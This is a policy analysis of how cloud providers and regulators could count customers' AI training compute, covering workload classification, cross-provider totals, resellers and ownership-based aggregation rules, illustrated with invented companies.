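When chips serve a chatbot, their utilization rises in the morning and falls at night. During pre-training, it stays flat for weeks, with dips when the developer saves a copy of the model or repairs a fault. The size of those copies is also a clue, since 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each. But a company that uses a model to summarize millions of documents also keeps its chips busy day and night, and simulations save their progress too.

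Generating attempts for RL is the hardest case. Like the document job, it may keep the chips busy around the clock, with little traffic between groups and no daily pattern. The provider may notice new parameters arriving at regular intervals, because the developer has to update the copies as the model learns. But a customer could delay or disguise these updates if it accepted somewhat slower training.

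Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags when few customers are training above the threshold. Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers large enough to examine, 20 of which are training above the threshold. If its classifier catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it produces 19 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. If the provider runs the test monthly and the errors are independent, an ordinary customer has a 46 percent chance of at least one false flag in a year.

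The conditions of a workload classification test matter as much as its reported accuracy. A researcher who runs a known training job and a known chatbot on the same hardware will find them easy to tell apart. That result is weak evidence that the method would work on customers who mix both on one cluster, and weaker evidence that it would work on customers who want to be misclassified. Before accepting a published figure, a regulator should ask whether the test included reinforcement learning, simulations and deliberately disguised workloads.

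### Asking the customer

As with training runs, the provider can also ask the customer how it uses the compute. The customer's answer can include distinctions that traffic patterns don't reveal, but it may be false. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting by AI companies may become less reliable as the incentives to obscure results grow, and they criticize existing policies for lacking practical means of spot-checking.

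A provider could combine the two methods. It could first count all use of advanced chips, which requires only the bill, and leave customers below the threshold alone. Customers above it could ask for a deduction by declaring how many chip-hours went to inference, simulation or recommenders. The provider would compare the declaration with the traffic and utilization it already records, and ask for more evidence if they did not match. Chip-hours that a customer declined to explain would count as training. BIS uses a similar default for ownership, where a data center's failure to provide enough information counts against the supplier.

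Fir could support its claim by naming its simulation software and pointing to its published forecasts. Hazel and Larch have services that anyone can try. Juniper is harder to check, because it could declare its 20 million chip-hours of RL attempts as user requests, which would bring it below the threshold. The provider might notice the missing daily pattern, or that Juniper's product has too few users to explain so much work. If it noticed neither, the signed declaration would still be evidence against Juniper later, provided the regulator had made false declarations punishable.

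## Adding up a customer's use across several cloud providers

A customer that rents from three cloud providers has a separate compute total at each, and none of the providers can work out the sum. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, names this as the main limitation of billing data. Each provider records only the use of its own chips, and chips that the customer owns appear in no provider's records.

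Maple, an invented AI developer, buys 25 million chip-hours in a year from a provider called Ridge, 25 million from Harbor and 30 million from Meadow. At 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, it uses 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP in total, which is above a threshold of 10^26. No provider sees more than 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the first of Egan and Heim's warning levels, at 50 percent of the threshold, so nobody checks Maple.

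The US remote-access rule has the same gap. Its limit of 12 million TPP applies to one data center or to linked ones, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, so a Chinese company could rent up to the limit from each of several unrelated operators.

### Why developers rent from several providers

Large developers have ordinary reasons to use several cloud providers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a well-documented case because it had to describe its contracts to investors before selling shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, it must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper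 Hand* (2026) adds a deal worth up to $84.5 billion for capacity associated with SpaceX, though Anthropic can largely cancel that deal with 90 days' notice. Stanciuc's *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (2026) reports that Anthropic also signed a six-year contract in August 2026 with Volta, which had only just launched.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that Anthropic has dozens of contracts for computing power, some with former cryptocurrency miners, because its executives realized late in 2025 that the company was running out. They also wanted alternatives to Nvidia's chips and turned to those of Amazon, Google and AMD. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic spent much of that money on their cloud services.

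A cross-provider total would make little difference to Anthropic's tier. In a 2023 comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan estimated that 10^26 operations on rented chips would cost at least $350 million. At that price, Anthropic's Microsoft commitment alone would buy more than 100 times that much compute. The total matters for developers of Maple's size, whose whole annual bill would be about $400 million.

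The figures are also harder to add when the chips differ, because an hour on a Google chip and an hour on an Nvidia chip are different amounts of compute. The total therefore has to be in FLOP, and every provider has to convert hours to FLOP in the same way. If Harbor assumed 100 percent utilization while Ridge and Meadow assumed 40 percent, Maple's total would be 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.15 × 10^26. It would be safer for providers to report chip types and hours and leave the conversion to whoever adds up the total.

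### Three ways to get one total

The simplest design is to ask the customer. Maple would declare how much compute it has used everywhere in the past twelve months, including on its own chips, which the other two designs would miss. The EU already relies on companies to calculate their own totals, both for AI models and for derivatives. But a provider can check a declaration only against its own billing records. Ridge sold Maple 25 million chip-hours, so it would notice if Maple declared 20 million, but it would have no reason to doubt a figure of 40 million. The regulator could therefore require customers to name all their providers, and ask some of those providers how much compute they supplied.

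Providers could instead share information about customers approaching the threshold, as Heim and Egan suggest, using private set intersection. This cryptographic technique lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest to each other. A provider would learn only if and when one of its near-threshold customers was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. A plain intersection finds shared customers but does not add up their use, so the providers would still have to exchange amounts for those customers or use a more elaborate technique that computes the total.

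Much depends on which customers go on the lists. If providers list only those above half the threshold, Maple is on none of them. A customer that divides its use evenly must still appear, which gives:

highest workable listing level = threshold ÷ number of providers

Dividing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP a year among five providers gives a level of 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year per provider, or about 1,600 chips in constant use. The lists would include many companies that never come near the threshold.

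In the third design, each provider reports its customers' use to a public body, such as BIS, which adds up the figures and tells providers which customers have moved to a higher tier. Providers don't see each other's records. But if Ridge were notified that Maple had crossed the threshold, it could still infer from its own records that Maple must be renting elsewhere.

In a variant of this design, the providers keep the records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers log all use under unique user identities and that regulators inspect the logs. The government would not have to keep a large commercial database, but inspectors who visited one provider at a time would still have to add up each customer's use across providers.

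| Design | Who holds the data | What links the accounts | If names do not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer declares its total | The customer | The customer's knowledge of its own accounts | An honest total is still right, but harder to verify |
| Providers exchange records | Each provider | An identifier that all providers use | Providers find no match, and nobody has the job of looking further |
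| Providers report to a public body | The public body | An identifier that all providers must collect | Staff can ask the customer or its providers for documents |

Both designs that rely on providers' records could also help against structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that structuring can probably be detected if providers share records.

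### Matching the accounts

Suppose Maple's account at Ridge is in the name of Maple AI, Inc., its account at Harbor belongs to a British subsidiary called Maple Research Ltd, and a salesperson at Meadow entered the customer's name as "Maple A.I." A clerk might guess that Maple AI, Inc. and "Maple A.I." are the same company. Private set intersection compares exact entries, so it would miss even that match.

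An identification number works better than a name for matching a customer's accounts across providers. Egan and Heim list a unique identifier, such as a tax number, among the details providers might collect. Financial regulators already use the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for companies that trade in financial markets, and a compute regulator could adopt it or issue its own. A provider would then ask for the code before renting out more than a certain amount of compute. Since providers can cap accounts, they could limit a customer without a code to a few hundred chips.

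This kind of identifier connects Maple AI's accounts at Ridge and Meadow but not the subsidiary's account at Harbor, because the subsidiary is a separate company with its own number. To connect the Harbor account, the regulator needs a rule on affiliated companies.

Matching can also overcount a customer's use. If two unrelated companies are both called Maple, a match by name would add their use together and might put a small firm in the top tier. The firm should be able to find out why and have the error corrected. That is easiest with a public body, which has all the figures and could take the firm's complaint.

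### The audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose

Avellar and Grunewald describe the reporting design in the most detail, in a list of ways to enforce export controls within about a year. They wrote before the November 2026 rule and designed the procedure for a possible condition limiting how much compute foreign cloud companies with US chips could sell to non-US customers, but a regulator could also use it for due diligence tiers.

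In a compute provisioning audit, the cloud provider first collects the logs showing which chips it allocated to each customer, along with billing or usage records for the period, and links them to the customer's unique identifier. Where it can, it adds measurements such as utilization or power draw. It then calculates the compute from the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilization and the time they were active. If the provider can't measure utilization, it can combine the billed hours with a default rate or infer the compute from power consumption.

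In the third step, the provider adds up all of a customer's jobs in the period and checks the result against the total billed chip-hours. For example, Ridge's logs for half a year might show two jobs for Maple on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second:

| Job | Chips | Hours | Utilization | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 45 percent | 7.5 million | 1.22 × 10^25 |
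| 2 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 35 percent | 3.0 million | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Total | | | | 10.5 million | 1.6 × 10^25 |

If Ridge billed Maple for 12 million chip-hours, 1.5 million are missing from the logs. Maple may have reserved chips and left them idle, or Ridge may have overlooked a job. At 40 percent utilization, the missing hours could amount to another 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Comparing billed and logged hours catches missing hours but not a wrong utilization rate. If Ridge recorded 30 percent for the first job instead of 45, the total would fall by about 4 × 10^24 FLOP without any change in the logged hours.

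Finally, the provider reports each customer's total to BIS or to an accredited auditor twice a year, with the supporting billing and utilization records. Because the audits are fairly intrusive, Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting them to customers in countries with a high risk of prohibited uses whose use exceeds a quarterly chip-hour threshold, which they don't specify.

Two reports a year are too infrequent for deciding which customers to check in advance. A customer that starts on 1 January with 50,000 chips reaches 10^26 FLOP by the end of February, and BIS would hear of it in July at the earliest. The reports would be more useful for finding customers that providers had put in the wrong tier. By adding each report to the previous one, BIS would get a twelve-month total every six months. That total would have identified Dogwood, which trained on either side of New Year, but only three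 months after its training ended.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits "medium" for effectiveness, meaning that the audits give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade them. They call the audits "relatively invasive" because the auditor needs limited or remote access to a company's systems, though not continuing access to its proprietary operational data. They also class the audits as "novel" because nobody yet uses them for export controls or in other verification systems. They based these ratings on their own judgment and did no empirical testing.

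The medium rating seems fair because the provider collects the data, calculates the totals and runs the cross-check, and the system for accrediting outside auditors does not yet exist. BIS could run its own check using export records, which show roughly how many chips a provider has received. A provider with 10,000 chips can sell at most about 44 million chip-hours in half a year. If its reports add up to much less, either chips stood idle or customers are missing from the reports.

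Avellar and Grunewald think that the audits would probably also need a platform for cloud providers to share information, because a customer can use several providers at once. Their model is the financial sector, where institutions exchange indicators of fraud. In the United States, this exchange is voluntary and concerns suspected wrongdoing, while adding up use across providers requires data on customers nobody suspects. The platform may be unnecessary. If every provider already reports per-customer totals to BIS, BIS can add them up itself, as long as the reports give a customer the same "unique identifier" at every provider, not an internal account number.

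### Resellers

Some companies rent chips from a provider and rent them out again. The provider bills only the reseller and may not know who the reseller's customers are. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate the details of these resellers where relevant. The October 2023 executive order, since revoked, directed the Commerce Department to make foreign resellers of US cloud services identify their customers. The November 2026 rule also covers indirect access, according to National Law Review. If a reseller in Norway passes on 800 H100s (12.8 million TPP) to a Chinese company, the data center counts as providing them.

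Resellers can make a customer's total too low or too high. Oak, a hypothetical reseller, buys 60 million chip-hours a year from Ridge. It sells 20 million to Pine, a developer, and 35 million to other customers, and uses the remaining 5 million itself. Pine also buys 35 million directly from Harbor.

| What the public body adds up for Pine | Million chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor's report only | 35 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
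| Harbor's and Oak's reports | 55 | 7.9 × 10^25 |
| Harbor's and Oak's reports, plus Ridge's report on Oak's customers | 75 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The second row is correct. The first is missing Oak's report. In the third, Ridge and Oak both report the same 20 million chip-hours, so those hours are counted twice and Pine wrongly appears to have crossed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Oak's use is also overstated, because its purchases from Ridge come to 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP but it used less than a tenth of that itself.

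Both errors disappear if each chip-hour counts only toward the last company in the chain:

own use = chip-hours bought − chip-hours resold

Oak's own use is then 5 million chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Oak's 5 million, Pine's 20 million and the other customers' 35 million add up to the 60 million chip-hours that Ridge billed to Oak. If the figures don't match, or Oak refuses to name its customers, the regulator can count the unexplained hours as Oak's own, which gives Oak a good reason to report.

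Cloud companies also resell AI models, which makes it less clear who uses the compute. According to Hindustan Times, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy access to Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If a provider bills a bank for using Claude and also bills Anthropic for the chips that run it, both invoices cover the same compute. Only the chip invoice should be counted, and it should go toward Anthropic's total.

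### Privacy, competition law and foreign providers

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes to ITIF the objection that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with privacy rules. A cross-provider total requires little information that is private in the usual sense. Providers would share a company's identifier and its chip-hours, which they already record for billing, and could keep the files on its owners and directors to themselves. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers use customer identifiers instead of legal names. This protects small customers best, because anyone in the industry could guess which company used 10^26 FLOP in two months.

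Competition law is a more serious obstacle to providers sharing customer records. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for cloud customers, and knowing how much each customer buys from each provider would help them set prices or avoid each other's clients. They also compete with some of those customers. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers, which also invest in it and compete with it, can see its prices and commercial terms. It would be unlikely to want each of them to know how much it buys from the others, since they could infer a lot about its plans for new models from those amounts.

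Egan and Heim want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance on what providers may share, or Congress to protect the exchange by law. They note that the two agencies have said a well-designed scheme for sharing cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a warning about a hacker contains much less commercial information than a list of customers and their purchases. Their other suggestion, that information flow only from companies to the government, avoids most of the antitrust problem, which is a strong reason to prefer a public body to an exchange between providers. They propose it for reports every six months on the amount of compute that providers contract to each region, but it would work as well for individual customers.

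A US agency cannot simply order a foreign cloud company to report its customers. Heim and Egan warn that if the United States acts alone, customers may move to countries with fewer rules, and US companies may transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. They expect data laws and the advantages of a nearby data center to slow this at first. In the longer term, they want matching rules in places with many data centers, such as the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore. They also suggest an intergovernmental organization like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

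The United States has leverage over foreign providers that need US chips, because BIS could make reports on customers a condition of an export license. Avellar and Grunewald had this setting in mind for their audits. WilmerHale observes that the November 2026 rule already appears to regulate a service that non-US companies provide, and opponents could raise the same objection to reporting duties abroad. BIS could reply that a buyer who objects to the condition is free to decline the chips. But the condition would not apply to providers that use chips from elsewhere, and a European provider's own national law might prevent it from giving customer records to a US agency. In those cases, the customer's declaration may be the only source for the missing part of the total.

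## Ownership thresholds for combining affiliated companies

Maple's accounts total 80 million chip-hours only if the count includes the Harbor account, which belongs to Maple's British subsidiary. If Maple AI, Inc. owns the whole subsidiary, almost any rule would combine the two. The decision is harder for a company with two equal owners, or one whose largest shareholder holds 30 percent. A counting rule therefore needs to set an ownership threshold and specify whether all of a company's compute, or only a share of it, counts toward an owner above that threshold.

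Two US rules with a 50 percent ownership threshold are the obvious models, but regulators wrote both to decide whether a restriction on one company extends to another, not to add up compute.

### The Treasury's 50 Percent Rule

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US sanctions. Americans generally may not do business with a person or company that OFAC has blocked. OFAC publishes a list of names, but a blocked company could get around a list by trading through an unlisted subsidiary.

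OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, even if the company itself is not listed. OFAC adds together the stakes of all blocked owners, whether they hold them directly or through other companies. Two unconnected blocked owners with 25 percent each are therefore enough.

OFAC applies its test to a chain of companies one link at a time. Suppose A is blocked, A owns 50 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of C.

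1. A holds 50 percent of B, so B counts as blocked.
2. B now counts as a blocked owner and holds 50 percent of C, so C counts as blocked too.

A's economic share of C, meaning the part of C's profits that would reach A if both companies paid out everything, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. The test does not use this figure. If C owned half of D and D owned half of E, E would also be blocked, although A's economic share of E would be only 6.25 percent.

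Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* explains that when blocked persons own less than half of a company, that company's own holdings are not counted as theirs, even pro rata. If A owned 49 percent of B and B owned all of C, C would not be blocked, although A's economic share of C would be 49 percent. If A instead owned 50 percent of B and B owned 50 percent of C, C would be blocked, although A's economic share would be only 25 percent.

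Direct and indirect stakes in a company are added together. If A owns half of B and 25 percent of C, and B owns another 25 percent of C, then all of B's stake counts toward A's total and C reaches the 50 percent threshold, even though A's economic share of C is 37.5 percent.

The rule depends on ownership, so it does not automatically cover a company that a blocked person runs with a 45 percent stake. OFAC advises caution with such companies because it may list them later. It also says that some sanctions programs, such as those on Cuba and Sudan in 2014, were broader and could apply on the basis of control.

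A US cloud provider already has to follow this rule, because renting chips to a blocked company is a transaction with it. But the provider can end a sanctions check once it is satisfied that blocked persons hold less than half of the customer, without establishing who the other owners are. A provider that wants to combine affiliates' compute needs to identify those owners too.

### The Affiliates Rule for exports

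Until September 2025, BIS applied Entity List restrictions to a listed company and any parts that were not legally distinct from it, such as branches. The restrictions did not apply to separately incorporated subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. BIS was concerned that listed companies could keep creating new subsidiaries to get around the list, and it often had to publish further rules to add them.

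BIS adopted OFAC's test in an interim rule, usually called the Affiliates Rule, that took effect on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The rule extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies, alone or together, own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. It extends BIS's military end-user list and its controls on certain blocked persons in the same way. It does not cover companies incorporated in the United States, even when a listed company owns them.

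BIS gives an example with two listed owners. Company A, which holds 35 percent of Company C, needs a license for every item under the export rules, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. Company B, which holds 15 percent, needs a license for fewer items, and BIS decides case by case. Together they hold 50 percent, so C falls under the rule and receives A's stricter terms. C would receive the same terms if A's and B's stakes were swapped. A fourth company, half-owned by C, also receives those terms.

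BIS chose 50 percent mainly for convenience, because exporters were already using that figure for sanctions and a lower one would have given them a second standard to apply. It invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower. Officials can list a company below 50 percent when they have specific evidence against it, and they can exclude one above 50 percent that poses no significant risk. BIS expected about 35 requests a year from companies that wanted their owner's listing changed.

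BIS addressed unknown ownership in Red Flag 29, a new entry in its list of warning signs for exporters. An exporter that knows a foreign customer has a listed owner must find out how large the stake is. If it cannot, it must get a license unless an exception applies, and its application must name the listed owner and explain how it tried to find the percentage. If BIS establishes that the stake is below 50 percent, it returns the application and notes that no license is required. An exporter that knows of no listed owner is still liable if one turns out to hold at least half, because the rule applies regardless of knowledge.

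None of this is in force in December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027, including for Red Flag 29. The bureau did not consider the public comments on the rule when it made the extension, and has left them for later rulemaking.

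National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* links both decisions to trade talks. China suspended new controls on rare earth minerals in return for the original pause, and the new date matches the end of the two countries' extended truce. BIS appears to have taken no further action by the start of December. Unless BIS acts, the rule will return in January, but it has been used in trade negotiations twice and could be again. OFAC's own rule applies throughout this period.

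### Passing on a status and adding up a volume

A restriction can pass from one owner to any number of companies without getting weaker. If A is blocked and owns half of each of ten companies, all ten are blocked, and OFAC never has to divide the restriction among them. Compute, however, is a quantity, so a rule that counts the same chip-hours toward two owners makes their combined total exceed actual use. Counting those hours toward neither owner may keep a large user out of the top tier.

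Aspen and Beech, two invented and unrelated companies, each own 25 percent of a developer called Chestnut. Small investors hold the rest. In one year, Chestnut uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Aspen and Beech use 4 × 10^25 each. If Aspen and Beech were both blocked, OFAC would treat Chestnut as blocked too, based on their combined 50 percent stake alone.

The 50 percent rules don't determine how to count Chestnut's compute toward a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even though the stakes add up to 50 percent. The provider could treat Chestnut as a separate customer, and none of the three companies would reach the threshold. It could add all of Chestnut's compute to each owner's total, which would give Aspen and Beech 1.2 × 10^26 each and put both in the top tier. It could add a quarter of it to each, which would leave them at 6 × 10^25. Or it could put all three companies in one group with 1.6 × 10^26, but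 then Aspen and Beech would count as a single customer only because they had invested in the same developer.

A compute regulator also cannot add up owners' stakes the way OFAC does. OFAC starts with a list of blocked persons and adds only their stakes. A compute regulator has no such list, since any company may turn out to be a large user. If it added the stakes of all owners, every company would reach 100 percent. It therefore has to count each owner's stakes separately, including those held through subsidiaries.

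The 50 percent rules also apply only downward, from an owner to the companies it owns. In its guidelines for the Affiliates Rule, BIS urges caution about the parent of a listed company but does not automatically restrict it. A provider counting compute has to work upward first, adding each subsidiary's compute to that of the company at the top of the group. The tier based on that total is a status, so the provider can then apply it to the subsidiaries without double counting.

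Alder and Birch, the sister companies from the first example, would each be in the third of four tiers if counted separately. Their combined compute puts the group in the top tier, so both get the most thorough checks. OFAC's rule is a good model for applying the group's tier to each company, but it doesn't cover how to add up their compute.

### A joint venture under three rules

The choice of wording matters most when a company has two equal owners. Spruce and Willow each own 50 percent of Yew, a joint venture that trains models. In a year, Spruce uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP of its own, Willow 5 × 10^25 and Yew 6 × 10^25. The top tier again starts at 10^26.

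Under full attribution, an owner above the ownership threshold receives all of the company's compute. Under pro rata attribution, it receives the share that matches its stake:

owner's total = own use + (economic share of each company × that company's use)

| Rule | Spruce's total | Willow's total | Parents in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attribution at 50 percent or more | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Both |
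| Full attribution above 50 percent | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Neither |
| Pro rata attribution | 1.1 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | Spruce |

The companies used 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP between them. With a threshold of "50 percent or more", the two parents' totals add up to 2.5 × 10^26, because Yew's compute counts twice. Double counting would be an error in a statistic on an industry's compute use, but it is easier to defend in a rule for tiers, because each parent may receive a complete copy of any model that Yew trains. The better objection to the threshold is that an owner with exactly half of the votes can usually block a decision but cannot force one, so Spruce cannot direct all of Yew's chips unless Willow agrees.

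With a threshold of more than 50 percent, no company can have two majority owners, so customers fall into groups that never overlap and every chip-hour counts exactly once. The drawback is that Yew becomes a separate customer with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, although two large developers back it.

The wording makes a difference only at exactly 50 percent, which is a common split for joint ventures. If Willow sells 1 percent of Yew to Spruce, both wordings give Spruce 1.4 × 10^26 and Willow 5 × 10^25. Under "50 percent or more", that sale takes Willow out of the top tier. Pro rata totals hardly change, with Spruce still at about 1.1 × 10^26 and Willow at 7.9 × 10^25.

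This stability is the best argument for pro rata attribution. The attributed shares also add up to the true total if the rule tracks every stake. But pro rata attribution is a poor measure of what a majority owner can do. Suppose Poplar does all of its training through a wholly owned subsidiary that uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If Poplar sells 20 percent of the subsidiary to passive investors, its pro rata total falls to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and it leaves the top tier, even though it still appoints the managers and decides how the chips are used.

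Long chains make this worse, because pro rata attribution multiplies the stakes. If Poplar owns 51 percent of company A, A owns 51 percent of B, and B owns 51 percent of C, there is a majority owner at every link, but Poplar's economic share of C is only 13 percent. If C uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, pro rata attribution adds about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to Poplar's total, while full attribution would add the whole amount.

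A regulator could combine the methods by counting all of a company's compute toward its majority owner, and dividing the compute pro rata among the owners if none has a majority. For Poplar, this is clearly better than pro rata alone, and for Yew it gives the result in the last row of the table. The regulator could also divide a venture's compute equally between the parents that run it together, whatever their stakes. That would make no difference to Yew, but in a 60/40 venture where both parents must approve every major decision, half the compute would count toward each.

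Two companies determined to stay below the threshold can get around any percentage rule. Suppose Spruce and Willow move all their training into two 50/50 ventures, each using 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a "more than 50 percent" rule, each venture is a separate customer below the threshold. Under pro rata attribution, each parent is assigned 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also below it. A "50 percent or more" rule works here because each parent is assigned the compute of both ventures, 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. But if the parents then give 2 percent of each venture to a friendly third company and keep 49 percent each, that rule fails too. Spruce and Willow would still run both ventures, and the provider could establish this only by looking at who makes the decisions.

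### Thresholds below 50 percent

A lower threshold would include the 49 percent owners, but it would also increase the number of owners that can be credited with the same compute. Under full attribution, the number of owners that can qualify for one company is at most 100 percent divided by the threshold.

| Threshold for full attribution | Most direct owners that can qualify |
|---|---|
| More than 50 percent | 1 |
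| 50 percent or more | 2 |
| 25 percent or more | 4 |
| 10 percent or more | 10 |

Most problems with ownership thresholds involve investors rather than joint-venture partners. Suppose a fund owns 25 percent of each of three rival developers, which use 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. If a 25 percent stake triggers full attribution, the fund's total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although it has rented no compute itself. If the fund's tier is then applied to the developers, all three move into the top tier because they share an investor. Pro rata attribution gives the fund 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which distorts the tiers less but is still a poor guide to what each company can build.

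Real developers often have investors of this kind. If a regulator set the threshold below Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, Anthropic's compute would count toward the totals of two of its competitors.

The January 2024 Commerce proposal used a 25 percent threshold only to decide which of a customer's owners the provider had to identify. A low threshold is reasonable for that because at most four people can each own 25 percent directly, and recording a passive investor's name wastes only a few minutes. But if the provider adds that investor's other companies to the customer's total, it may check the wrong firms for a year.

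A threshold as low as 10 percent would therefore need an exemption for owners who do not influence how a company uses its chips. To qualify, an owner could be required to show that it appoints none of the company's managers, has no access to its models and shares no cloud accounts with it. Staff would have to assess each application, and most would probably come from ordinary investment funds. It seems more efficient to attribute compute to majority owners automatically and look at smaller stakes only when there are other signs of influence.

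Under BIS's Affiliates Rule, a listed company's significant minority stake in a customer, or overlap between their boards, is a warning sign that calls for more checks. It does not bring the customer under the restrictions.

### When common ownership is not enough

US banking rules offer a precedent for deciding when to combine quantities across affiliated companies. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so they need to know whether two businesses with the same owner count as one customer. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, says that common ownership alone does not determine the answer.

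FinCEN (2001) first ruled on the case of a man who owned three incorporated businesses. Each had its own account and tax number, but he regularly used one business's money to pay the others' expenses. FinCEN said that common ownership did not by itself require a bank to add up the businesses' transactions, but that it could be relevant alongside other facts.

FinCEN's general guidance, *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), says a bank should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all. The presumption no longer applies if the bank learns otherwise, for example because the businesses share employees and an address, one repeatedly pays another's bills, or the owner pays personal expenses from a business account. Banks only have to use information they obtain in the ordinary course of business.

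In FinCEN's example, two companies have the same owner and address and constantly mix their funds. An employee of one deposits $6,000, and an employee of the other deposits $5,000 on the same day. The bank has to report $11,000. If the companies were run separately, it would not have to report either deposit, even though the same person owned both.

This approach would leave Alder and Birch in the third tier unless the provider found that they operated as one business. A cloud provider is well placed to notice some signs of that, such as the same engineers administering both accounts, one company paying the other's bill, or both drawing on a single block of reserved chips. It may also see large files moving between the accounts, though it would not know whether they contained a model.

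FinCEN's presumption makes sense for cash. A person who owns a restaurant, a laundry and a car wash may bank a few thousand dollars from each every day, and adding up those deposits would produce many useless reports. Few ordinary owners have several companies that each rent thousands of advanced chips. A majority owner that does can usually order those companies to pool their work at short notice, even after the provider has finished its checks.

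For large compute customers, it therefore seems better to reverse the presumption, so that the provider combines companies with the same majority owner unless they can show that they operate independently. The Affiliates Rule works this way, because a company above 50 percent ownership can ask for an exclusion. A regulator would still have to define independence narrowly, since a parent can keep two subsidiaries apart until it needs their combined chips.

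| Rule | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC's 50 Percent Rule | Blocked owners together hold 50 percent or more | The company is blocked |
| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Listed owners together hold 50 percent or more | The strictest owner's license terms apply |
| Commerce proposal of 2024 | An individual owns 25 percent or has substantial control | The provider identifies the individual |
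| FinCEN's guidance | Commonly owned businesses do not operate independently | The bank adds up their cash transactions |

In the summary of its November 2026 remote-access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells data centers to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China and the other restricted countries, without naming a percentage. A data center that follows this literally will collect information on even small stakes, although the license requirement depends on where a company is headquartered.

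### What a provider can find out about owners

The provider can first ask the customer, which knows its direct shareholders, for its share register, a chart of the companies above it and a signed statement that both are complete. The provider can then check parts of this against company registries, published accounts and commercial databases. BIS notes that some vendors already calculate 50 percent ownership for sanctions checks.

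OFAC's rule requires more ownership tracing than a majority test because it adds together the stakes of blocked owners. Ten blocked owners with 5 percent each reach its 50 percent threshold, so a thorough check has to include minor shareholders. Under a majority test, the provider can ignore most minor shareholders if it checks whether one owner is behind several stakes. For example, if Poplar owns all of two companies that each hold 30 percent of a third, Poplar holds 60 percent of the third company even though no shareholder on its register has a majority.

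There is little evidence on how much work this takes. BIS estimated that the Affiliates Rule would lead to 245 more license applications a year at about 29 minutes each, and 35 more requests for changes to listings at 15 hours each. That comes to roughly 650 hours a year for all exporters and their customers. These figures cover filing forms but not the research into owners that comes first, which is probably more work. BIS argued that companies should already be doing this research for sanctions, but it conceded that the rule might take more time and staff than searching a list of names.

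The Commerce proposal's average of 20 minutes per cloud customer is also a poor guide to how long tracing ownership takes, because it includes many small accounts. A customer near the top tier may have a parent in one country, a holding company in another and several investment funds above both. A provider could spend days on each of a few dozen such customers but not on each of thousands, which is a reason to trace ownership only for customers whose own use is already substantial.

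With this shortcut, a provider that traces owners only above 2 × 10^25 FLOP would miss a group that spreads 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over ten subsidiaries at 1.2 × 10^25 each. The provider could ask every customer above a much lower level for the name and identification number of its majority owner, and trace ownership fully only for groups whose combined use is large. A public body could also use the identification number to connect Maple Research's account at Harbor to Maple AI's accounts elsewhere.

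According to BIS, ownership records fail most often when a company on a restricted-party list is privately held, and in jurisdictions that limit access to accurate ownership data. A customer may also hide a stake, for example by having someone else hold the shares in name only, in which case the registry will show the wrong owner.

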